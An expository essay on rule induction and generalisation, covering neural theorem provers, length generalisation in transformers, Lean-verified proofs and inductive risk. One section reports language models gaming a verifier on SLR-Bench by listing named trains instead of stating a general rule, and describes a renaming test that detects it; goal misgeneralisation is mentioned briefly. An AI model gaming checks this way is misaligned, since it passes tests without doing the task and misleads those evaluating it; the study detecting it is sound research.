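ILP systems search for rules by testing one candidate after another. Rocktäschel and Riedel wanted to learn rules by gradient descent instead. This is the standard way to train neural networks, and it reduces errors by making many small changes to a network's numbers. It works only if small changes to a rule have small effects on what the rule implies.

Neural theorem provers build on backward chaining, a method that works backwards from a query. To establish that Abe is Bart's grandfather, a logic program looks for that fact in its database, or for a rule with a matching conclusion, such as "X is Y's grandfather if X is the father of Z and Z is a parent of Y". It then substitutes Abe for X and Bart for Y and tries to establish the two conditions in the same way. Symbols must match exactly, so a rule about a "grandfather" can't be used to answer a query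 about a "grandpa".

A neural theorem prover gives each relation and each object a vector, which is a list of numbers, and compares the vectors. The similarity of two symbols is e^−d, where d is the distance between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The user also supplies rule templates, which fix the shape of a rule but leave its relations open:

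r(X, Y) ← s(X, Z), t(Z, Y)

Training then finds vectors for r, s and t. Suppose the database contains fatherOf(abe, homer) and parentOf(homer, bart). Suppose also that after training, r has a similarity of 0.9 to grandfatherOf, s has 0.95 to fatherOf, and t has 0.8 to parentOf. The query grandfatherOf(abe, bart) goes through these steps:

1. The query matches the rule's conclusion with similarity 0.9, so X is Abe and Y is Bart.
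2. The system must now establish s(abe, Z) and t(Z, bart).
3. The condition s(abe, Z) matches fatherOf(abe, homer) with similarity 0.95, so Z is Homer.
4. The condition t(homer, bart) matches parentOf(homer, bart) with similarity 0.8.

A proof's score is the lowest similarity in it, which is 0.8 here. The system also tries other proofs, such as matching the query directly with fatherOf(abe, homer). If Bart's vector has a similarity of 0.3 to Homer's, that proof scores at most 0.3. The query gets the score of its best proof, 0.8. A query about grandpaOf would get the same score if grandpaOf had a similarity of at least 0.8 to r.

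During training, the system hides a known fact and tries to prove it from the rest of the database. It adjusts the vectors to raise the scores of known facts and lower those of false ones, which it makes by swapping other objects into known facts. Each step changes only the weakest match in the best proof, so a step on this query would move t and parentOf closer together. To read a learned rule, we replace r, s and t with the nearest known relations. The rule's score is the lowest of those three similarities, again 0.8.

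Rocktäschel and Riedel tested the method on four databases. One lists 244 countries with their neighbours and locations, and the task was to identify the region of each of 20 test countries. In the hardest version, the system had to reason from the neighbours of a country's neighbours. It scored 56.7 out of 100, compared with 48.4 for ComplEx, a network that rates each fact directly from its vectors. But on a database of family relations, it ranked correct answers much lower than ComplEx did. A version trained together with ComplEx outperformed ComplEx on three of the four databases.

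The method was also very slow. With 1,000 facts, a rule with two conditions can produce a million proofs of a single query, and gradient descent learns from only one of them. *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2018) made the method feasible on larger databases by considering only the highest-scoring proofs.

### Good predictions without the right rule

The original tests mostly measured how well the system predicted facts, because nobody knows the complete set of true rules behind a real database. De Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, built artificial databases around rules they had chosen and checked how often the system found those rules.

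| Conditions in the rule | Chance that a true fact outscores a false one | Rules found | Rules found with more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 48% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 4% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2% | 64% |

The system predicted facts fairly well even when it almost never found the rule. De Jong and Sha explain this with the rule "everyone who has a brother has a sibling". If Emily has a brother, the system can prove that she has a sibling either by learning this rule or by treating "has a brother" and "has a sibling" as near-synonyms. Training strengthens whichever proof starts with the higher score. The synonym proof gives the right answer for Emily, but similarity works in both directions, so that proof also supports the false conclusion that everyone with a sibling has a brother.

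To fix this, they let training improve several proofs at once, including at least one of each type. The system could have learned the rules all along, but its good predictions had hidden its failure to find them.

### Later rule learners

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) applies gradient descent to ILP without comparing vectors. Its system, differentiable inductive logic programming, lists every clause that fits a template and gives each possible pair of clauses a probability of being the right definition. It applies all the pairs to the background facts and averages their conclusions, weighted by probability. Training then shifts probability towards pairs whose conclusions agree with the examples.

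From the numbers 0 to 6, the system learned which numbers are divisible by 3. Its rules amount to "0 is divisible by 3, and if a number is divisible by 3, so is the number three above it". These rules are correct for numbers of any size. By contrast, when a programmer trained a standard neural network on the numbers from 100 to 1,024 to play a game based on divisibility by 3 and 5, it failed on numbers below 100.

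Evans and Grefenstette write that their system is "doomed to generalise", because its rules cannot name particular objects. This prevents it from listing cases one by one, but training may still fail to find the right rule. Only 10% of runs solved the divisibility task, and success depended on the random starting weights. Running the system many times and keeping the result that best fits the examples addresses this. The system tolerated up to 20% wrong labels, but it needed so much memory that Evans and Grefenstette restricted it to relations between at most two objects. A more recent system, *ANDRE* (2026), also learns by gradient descent but does not use rule templates.

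In *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) returned to the problem of scaling neural theorem provers. Their conditional theorem provers generate a few rules to suit each query instead of trying every rule. On a database about nations, two rules per query were enough, where the original system had tried sixty. The researchers also trained the provers on family puzzles with two to four links between relatives and tested them on puzzles with up to ten. Most of the networks they used for comparison became much less accurate as the puzzles grew, but the LSTM, an older type, did surprisingly well.

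These systems must all be retrained for each database. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, trained a single model on random logical formulas and applied it to real datasets without further training. Instead of the names of attributes, such as "fever", the model uses 18 statistics for each one, including how often it is present in positive and in negative examples. On 14 datasets its rules were right 69.7% of the time on average, compared with 82.7% for the best method that trained on each dataset separately.

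Phua also measured how often the model recovered a known rule exactly. The rate fell from 99.5% for rules with a single condition to 24.0% for rules with four alternatives of three conditions each, while predictions remained 85% to 100% accurate. As in de Jong and Sha's experiments, high accuracy did not reliably show that the model had found the rule. The model can only use attributes of a single case, so it could not express the rule about grandfathers, which relates several people.

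### Is a score of 0.8 a belief in a law?

A rule's score of 0.8 could mean that the rule has a 0.8 probability of being true in every case, or that it holds in 80% of cases. On the first reading, the probability that the next 100 cases all obey the rule is at least 0.8. On the second, if the cases are independent, it is 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion.

In Rocktäschel and Riedel's system, the score measures how close the rule's vectors are to those of the relations we use to read it. It has neither of those meanings. Some of the rules the system learned from the country database and a medical database show the difference. The last column of the table follows from what the relations mean.

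| Learned rule | Score | True without exception? |
|---|---|---|
| X is in Y if X is in Z and Z is in Y | 0.90 | Yes |
| X interacts with Y if X interacts with Z and Z interacts with Y | 0.88 | Not in general |
| X is a kind of Y if X is a kind of Z and Z is a kind of Y | 0.77 | Yes |
| X is in Y if X borders Z and Z is in Y | 0.63 | No |

The second and third rules come from the same medical database. The rule about interactions has the higher score, even though it has exceptions, since two drugs can each interact with an enzyme without interacting with each other. The other rule has no exceptions, because anything that is a kind of virus also belongs to every broader category that includes viruses. The last rule fails for Egypt, which borders Israel but is not in Asia, but it still helped to guess a country's region when the database did not give it.

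De Jong and Sha likewise warn against reading the scores as probabilities. In one experiment, they varied how often a rule with a single condition held. Their improved system found the rule in every run when it had no exceptions, and in 90% of runs when it held only 80% of the time, so finding a rule is little evidence that it is a law. It seems best to treat such a rule as a tendency and measure its strength by how often the conclusion is true when the conditions are. Phua's model, for example, produced the rule that patients with above-median glucose and above-median age have diabetes. Its predictions were right 68% of the time.

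The weights in Evans and Grefenstette's system are closer to degrees of belief, since each is a probability that some pair of clauses is the right definition. But when the examples contained no errors, successful runs put essentially all the weight on one definition, even after seven numbers. Haldane's rule, by contrast, gives a law a probability of 8/9 after seven successes. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit the examples, and nothing in the procedure allows for unseen cases that might not fit.

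Probabilities also combine differently from scores. Suppose two proofs of the same fact each have a probability of 0.8 of being sound. A neural theorem prover takes the higher score, which is 0.8. But if the proofs use separate evidence, the probability that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If they use the same evidence, it is still 0.8. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) describes a method that tracks the evidence behind each proof to calculate the correct value. For laws, *Parameter Learning of Logic Programs for Symbolic-Statistical Modeling* (2011) defines probabilities over complete possible worlds. These satisfy the Gaifman condition, so a law's probability expresses a belief about every case.

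### How a finite proof covers infinitely many cases

The first odd number is 1, the first two add up to 4, the first three to 9 and the first four to 16. These examples suggest that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². Mathematical induction proves this in two steps:

- The formula holds for n = 1, because 1 = 1².
- If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

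The case of 5 follows from the case of 4, the case of 6 from the case of 5, and so on. Nobody has to check these cases one by one, because the second step assumes only that the formula holds for n. Many proofs that don't use induction also reason about an arbitrary n. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n, because it equals n(n + 1) and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even.

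Examples alone could not have established either law. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. An attempt to prove by induction that the formula always gives primes would fail at the inductive step, because one value being prime does not imply that the next is.

A language model can do this kind of reasoning by writing a proof in Lean's language. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. For a proof by induction, Lean requires a proof of the starting case and a proof that the statement holds for n + 1 if it holds for n. If a step fails, the model can use the error message to try again.

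The model has learned which steps tend to work, and it can be wrong, like any other generalisation from examples. But the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on what the model learned. Lean rejects invalid steps, just as a verifier rejects a wrong loop invariant, so a bad guess only wastes time. If the model finds no proof, the conjecture may still be true.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from known ones at the negative even numbers, lie on the vertical line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this would keep the number of primes up to any given size as close as possible to its expected value.

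There are infinitely many such zeros, but a computer can check whether all those up to a given height on the plane are on the line, as *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) explains. A related function, Z(t), takes real values and changes sign as it passes through a zero on the line, so counting sign changes gives a minimum number of zeros there. A separate calculation gives the total number of zeros up to that height, on or off the line. If the two numbers are equal, every zero up to that height is on the line.

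People used this kind of check for more than a century. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a history that appeared nine months before the proof, lists 15 zeros checked in 1903, 1,104 in 1950 (by Alan Turing, using an early computer), and 10 trillion in 2004. It calls the computations "overwhelming evidence". *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12* (2020) raised the figure to 12,363,153,437,138 zeros. It also made the calculation rigorous by replacing each rounded number with a range certain to contain the true value.

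This work proved the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of about 3 trillion, but infinitely many zeros above that height remain unchecked. A first exception at a height of 10^30 would be consistent with all these results. We also can't learn much from the number of confirming cases. Under Haldane's rule, the chance that the hypothesis is false would be about 8 in 100 trillion. The rule gives an even smaller chance for the Mertens conjecture, which has 10^16 confirming cases but is false. The Mertens conjecture also implies the Riemann hypothesis, so it cannot be more probable than the Riemann hypothesis, as the rule would suggest.

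On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released the proof that he had found with Claude, in the form of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, on four grounds:

- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
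- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third checks matter because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The last check protects against mistakes in Lean itself. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

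Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family of functions. On 25 November a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers. Understanding the proof has taken longer than checking it. The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

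### Why nobody can prove that all copper melts at the same temperature

Induction works for whole numbers because every one of them can be reached from 0 by repeatedly adding 1, and because facts about n can have consequences for n + 1. Samples of copper have no such order, and even if we number them, the melting point of one does not logically imply that of the next. A chemist who infers one from the other is relying on a general law about copper, which is what a proof by induction would be meant to establish.

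One could instead try to derive the melting point from the laws of physics. A successful derivation would prove only that if these laws are true and copper has this atomic structure, then it melts at this temperature. The evidence for the laws and the structure still comes from finitely many observations. Even if a computer checks every step, the conclusion cannot be more certain than the premises together.

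A proof that a program never overwrites a protected file covers every possible input. But it assumes that the processor and memory behave as the formal model describes, so a faulty memory chip can still corrupt the file.

Proof is still useful for empirical laws because it establishes what else must be true if the laws are true. If physicists derive a melting point from their theory and a careful measurement gives a different value, at least one of their assumptions is false. The proof does not identify which one, but it rules out an error in the derivation.

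## Do neural networks learn the rule or only the cases?

A network that only labels its inputs never states its rule, so one way to find out what it has learned is to test it on inputs longer than any in its training. Suppose a network is trained on strings of up to 50 letters to tell whether the number of a's is even. The intended rule works at any length, but a network that has memorised answers, or found a method that works only up to 50 letters, will do badly on strings of 500. Researchers call success on this test length generalisation.

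### How long do the examples have to be?

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) works out what an ideal learner would need. Its learner, the Minimum-Complexity Interpolator, sees the correct label of every string up to some length N and outputs the simplest rule that fits them all. No other learner can guarantee success with a smaller N, because if two rules of the permitted complexity agree on every string up to length N, any learner has to guess between them.

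A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, and its final state determines its answer. If the true rule needs c states, the labels of all strings up to length 2c − 2 are enough to learn it. The rule "the number of a's is even" needs two states, for "even so far" and "odd so far", so strings of up to two letters are enough. With only the letters a and b, there are seven such strings, counting the empty one, and from their labels the learner gets the right answer for strings of every length.

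The formula comes from sorting the 2c states of two c-state automata into groups that behave alike on all strings up to a given length. At length zero, there are at most two groups, accepting and rejecting. If allowing one more letter splits no group, allowing still longer strings won't split any either. There can be at most 2c groups, so strings of up to 2c − 2 letters are enough to reveal any difference between the automata. The learner can be sure it has finished only if it knows an upper limit on c, because larger automata may also fit the seven labels.

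Context-free grammars are more expressive and allow phrases inside phrases to any depth, as in nested brackets. Chen and colleagues showed that no program can take the size of a grammar and compute a length N such that examples up to that length are enough to learn it. If one could, we could decide whether two grammars produce the same strings by comparing them on every string up to length N, and no algorithm can decide that in general. The learner still reaches the right grammar eventually, as in Gold's framework.

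The same is true of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that there is no computable bound on the string length required for transformers with two or more layers if their numerical precision can grow with the input. If transformers round numbers to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, a bound exists but grows exponentially with the size of the rule, and some rules require strings that long.

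Using longer examples can also help far more than adding short ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) derives a bound in which the number of examples needed depends on how often a random string is long and varied enough to be informative. Suppose the strings are made from two letters and the threshold in the bound is 20. For strings of length 20, the bound guarantees only that about one in a million is informative. For strings of length 40, it guarantees that more than half are, so the number of examples needed falls by a factor of nearly 600,000.

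### What transformers do with longer inputs

Transformers have repeatedly failed to extend the even-number rule, which the ideal learner learns from seven strings. They fail even when no string contains more than 50 a's. Yet they extend the rule "there are more than k a's" almost perfectly.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain the contrast by writing both rules in a small counting language that closely matches what transformers can compute. "More than 50 a's" is a single comparison. The even-number rule becomes a list: the number of a's is 0, or 2, or 4, and so on up to 50. The number of examples that guarantees success grows exponentially with the formula's length. This is an upper limit, so it does not prove that transformers need that many examples, but it is consistent with the failures. The contrast is also a practical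 case of Goodman's point about vocabulary, because a rule that is simple for an automaton can be a long list of cases for a transformer.

Many results fall between complete success and complete failure. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* describes an experiment with 20 random starting points and inputs of length up to 51.

The paper (2026) reports an average accuracy of 60% at length 511, which rose to about 85% after a change that rescaled one quantity whose effect grows with length. Both averages are below the 100% that a network would score at every length if it had learned the exact rule. The change also made exact solutions less rare. The volume of parameter settings that solve the task exactly at length n shrinks in proportion to 1/n³ in the original design, but only in proportion to 1/n in the new one.

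Results on addition are similarly mixed. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, although those trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones. A 2024 model trained on 20-digit sums got 97.9% of 100-digit sums right using an encoding that marks each digit's place in its number, according to a survey table in *Position as Probability* (2025).

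Training on a related task can also help a network handle longer inputs. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, and the networks failed on longer ones. When the networks also learned to subtract numbers of up to 32 digits, their addition often extended towards 32 digits. Learning to copy the first number, an unrelated task in the same format, did not help. The results varied considerably with the random starting point. Reusing a procedure across tasks is more than memorising sums, but the length of the sums the networks could do still depended on the lengths they had seen in training.

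### Listing the cases instead of stating the rule

We can ask a language model to write down its rule. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with SLR-Bench, a set of 1,000 tasks about trains. Each task describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to give a short logical rule for the eastbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A program then checks whether the answer labels every train correctly.

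Some answers passed this check without stating any general rule. On one task, GPT-5 mini's answer individually listed trains 0 through 9 as eastbound. On another, GPT-5's answer was a list in the form of a rule, which said that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, each identified by name.

Helff and colleagues detected case listing by running each answer again on a copy of the task in which every train and car had a new name but the same colour and other attributes. "It has a red car" still works on the copy, but "Train 0 is eastbound" fails because no train has that name any more. They classed an answer as case listing if it passed the original check but failed on the copy.

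The table gives the number of case listings among the 250 tasks at each level of difficulty. The last column counts only answers that also passed the renaming test.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved by a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
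| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The original check alone would have misleadingly ranked GPT-5 nano above GPT-5. GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on the hard tasks and GPT-5 about 50%, although GPT-5 nano found a rule for only 3% of them. ALBI's tests of logic programs had the same weakness.

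Case listing became more common as the tasks got harder. For GPT-5 mini, it also increased with reasoning effort, from none at low effort to more than 80 cases at high effort. But the extra effort helped the model find real rules, raising its score on the hard tasks from 8% to 44%.

Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers during training and rewards those that pass. The models they believe lacked this training never listed cases. The comparison is weakened by their having to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and by OLMo-3 32B, which had the training but never listed cases. Its successor, OLMo-3.1, had more of the same training and listed cases 13 times.

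A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each, using the original check to reward one copy and the renaming test to reward the other. In the first run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The original check's score then kept rising while the renaming test's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This was one pair of runs with a small model on one kind of task, but the runs differed only in the check used for rewards, so the weakness of the original check probably caused the gap.

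The renaming test would still miss some lists. A model could describe each eastbound train in turn by its colours and other attributes, and changing the names would not affect that list. Testing the answer on new trains would show that the model had only listed cases.

### Rules that models do find

GPT-5 found rules for half of the hard tasks, which is good evidence that language models can do more than list cases. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) compared earlier models with people on 112 rules, using human data from a 2016 experiment. The learner has to work out what a made-up word such as "wudsy" means. In each of 25 rounds per rule, it sees up to five shapes, decides which are wudsy, and then gets the correct answers.

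Thirty-four of the rules, such as "blue or small", can be applied by looking at one object. On these, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of objects correctly in the last quarter of the rounds, compared with 93.2% for people. The other 78 rules require comparing an object with the rest of its set, as in "the only blue object". On these, GPT-4 scored 73.7% and people 79.2%. Gemma 7B, a much smaller model from 2024, almost matched people with 78.4%.

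The results looked worse when Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule. After the final round, its stated rule was equivalent to the true one for 44% of the 34 simpler rules and none of the other 78. When the true rule was "blue or small", it gave "small triangles and small rectangles", which accounted for only 70% of the labels. On the simpler rules, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96% of the time, so it seems to have been using the rules it stated, even when they were wrong. A Bayesian model with built-in logical concepts recovered 82% of the simpler rules and 23% of the others. There is no comparable figure for people, who may also label objects well without being able to state the rule.

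The models in this comparison date from 2019 to 2024. SLR-Bench suggests that later models are much better at stating rules, since GPT-5 solved 50% of the benchmark's hard tasks and GPT-4o solved only 1%.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models generate the simplest hypotheses that explain a set of observations. They invented small worlds, each a hierarchy of nonsense categories, so that models could not rely on facts about real animals. They removed some facts from each world, and the model had to generate facts that explained the observations.

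An answer can explain everything and still be needlessly complicated. In an example with real animals, the best explanation consists of three hypotheses: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. Each helps explain three observations. Another answer keeps the first two but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals", "all squirrels are mammals" and "all cats are hairy". Its five hypotheses each help explain two observations on average, so its quality score is 2/3.

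With one hypothesis to find and a single level of categories, every model in the main test got more than 80% right. When there were several hypotheses to find, adding a second level of categories cut most models' accuracy from above 80% to below 50%. A later version of the study added two newer models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, which did better. With small hierarchies they explained the observations almost every time, but they found the simplest explanation noticeably less often. One common error was to repeat an observation as a hypothesis, which is another form of listing cases.

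In these worlds, the simplest explanation is true by design. The test therefore measures whether models tend toward simple explanations, not how often such explanations are true elsewhere.

### Looking for counterexamples

A learner that can choose its own examples can test its rule. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspected "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and be told that it fitted. But the rule was "any three increasing numbers", so every triple that fitted this guess would also fit the rule. Trying 1, 2, 3, which the guess excludes, would show that the guess was too narrow.

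Only six people announced the correct rule on their first try. They had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among those whose first announcement was wrong.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of the task to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. Each played 80 games of up to 45 turns. All 11 proposed more confirming triples than contradicting ones, with ratios of contradicting to confirming triples from 0.14 to 0.72. Their success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompts that encouraged the six reasoning models to consider opposites raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%.

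Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but other abilities mattered too. When Qwen3-32B used extended reasoning, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Some newer models do look for counterexamples. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. A player might see three vertebrates and have to discover that the hidden category is "animal". GPT-5.2-Chat used only 27.3% of its tests to confirm its current guess and won 75% of its games. Models without extended reasoning used 66% to 82% of their tests this way, and the best of them won 41%. GPT-5 nano, also a recent model, won only 12%. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra, but its efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it chooses informative tests.

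Confirming tests are sometimes useful. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that the best test depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. If the guess is "any three increasing numbers" and the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets the answer "no", so the guess is wrong. Triples that don't fit the guess could never show this. Both studies mostly used games in which the first guess is likely to be too narrow, which gives an advantage to models that test outside their guesses. A model that had learned to always test this way would struggle when its guess was too broad.

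## How sure should a system be before it acts on a general belief?

A learner that chooses its tests well must still decide when to stop testing and rely on its rule. The philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that evidence alone cannot settle this. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence for "this drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient" than for "this batch of belt buckles has no defects". Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

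Carl Hempel later named the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". In his analysis, which Douglas (2000) describes in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, a rule for accepting hypotheses needs a value for each of four outcomes: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one and rejecting a true one. Hempel proposed taking these values from the goals of science, such as a reliable and systematic body of knowledge, when accepting a hypothesis leads to no particular action.

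### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a law is true. Let C be the cost of acting on the law if it is false, and M the cost of holding back if it is true. If the two correct decisions cost nothing, acting costs (1 − p)C on average and holding back costs pM. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)C < pM, which is the same as

p > C/(C + M).

Suppose every message with a certain link has so far been spam, and a company considers deleting all such messages unread. If the law "every message with this link is spam" is true, reading them wastes $1,000 of staff time. If it is false, deleting them loses the company an order worth $999,000. The second loss is 999 times the first, so the company should delete the messages only if the probability that the law is true is above 0.999.

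Under Haldane's rule, a law with a prior probability of 1/2 has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. This reaches 999/1000 after 998 successes. The two options then have the same expected loss, and one more success makes deletion the better choice. A law with a prior probability of 1/1000 reaches 999/1000 only after 998,000 successes.

Deciding about a single message takes much less evidence than adopting the permanent policy. Under Haldane's rule, the chance that the next message is an exception after n successes is 1/(n + 2)², which falls below 1/1000 after 30 successes. Under Laplace's rule, it takes 998 successes to bring that chance down to 1/1000. Laplace's rule never justifies the permanent policy, because it gives the law probability zero.

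Some statisticians refuse to assign prior probabilities. They can use Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Exceptions may be too rare to show up in a run of messages, however long, so a policy of deleting after a long enough run could still lose nearly $999,000 on average. Never deleting loses at most $1,000, so the minimax choice is never to delete, however many successes the company sees. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, called the criterion "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", though he allowed that such caution is sometimes appropriate.

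### Who should choose the threshold?

Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for everyone will be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest threshold doesn't help, because the monkeys would go without a vaccine that was good enough for them. The problem is worse for laws, since they bear on many decisions in which mistakes do different amounts of harm.

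Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 99% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest to his view. He also admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities and does not resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

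Douglas adds that value judgments enter long before anyone calculates a final probability. Her examples are studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals. The researchers must choose a level of statistical significance, and for any given experiment a stricter level means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. They must also decide which data are sound and which background assumptions to use. People who receive only the final result cannot weigh these choices. Douglas also argues that scientists, whose statements carry authority, share responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of their errors.

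Jeffrey's proposal suits software with many kinds of users. A spam filter, for example, can report a probability and let each company choose a threshold. But the companies also need to know which prior the filter used, because the same run of successes can give a law a probability of 0.999 under one prior and 0.5 under another. A program that deletes messages automatically applies a threshold whether or not its designers considered the consequences of mistakes.

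### When new cases differ from the sample

The figure of 998 assumes that future messages resemble past ones. Suppose all 998 were in English and the company now starts to receive messages in Welsh. We can divide the prior probability as follows:

- 0.5 on the law that every message with the link is spam.
- 0.05 on the possibility that this holds for English messages but not for all Welsh ones.
- 0.45 on the possibility that exceptions occur equally often in both languages, with every exception rate equally likely.

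After n English messages that are all spam, the law's probability is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.45/(n + 1)).

This is about 0.908 when n is 998, and it stays below 0.91 as n grows, much as the probability of the law about ravens levelled off at 0.6. Welsh messages would help at this point, whereas more English ones would not. If every exception rate among Welsh messages is equally likely under the English-only rule, 316 Welsh messages that are all spam raise the law's probability above 0.999.

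The calculation included the English-only rule only because someone thought of it. Without that rule, the result would have been 0.999, with no sign of a problem. The same gap between training and use makes goal misgeneralisation possible, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal that happened to fit its training.

### How positive examples can count against a broad rule

Gold's theorem relies on positive examples never contradicting a rule that is too broad, but they can make such a rule improbable if we know how the examples were chosen. Suppose each example is drawn at random from the things the true rule covers. A rule that covers N things then gives each of them a probability of 1/N, and n examples a probability of (1/N)^n. If another rule that fits the examples is k times as broad, each example lowers its odds relative to the narrower rule by a factor of k. This is the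 size principle, which *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) made part of a theory of how people generalise.

For example, suppose a hidden rule covers some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and three candidate rules start with equal probability. The examples are 20, 70, 40 and then 36.

| Rule | Numbers covered | After 20 | After 20, 70, 40 | After 36 as well |
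|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 10 | 0.769 | 0.991 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.154 | 0.008 | 0.941 |
| All numbers | 100 | 0.077 | 0.001 | 0.059 |

"Even numbers" covers five times as many numbers as "multiples of 10", so three examples that fit both rules favor "multiples of 10" by a factor of 5³ = 125, even though the learner has seen no negative example. When 36 appears as an example, it rules out "multiples of 10", and the learner moves to the next narrowest rule.

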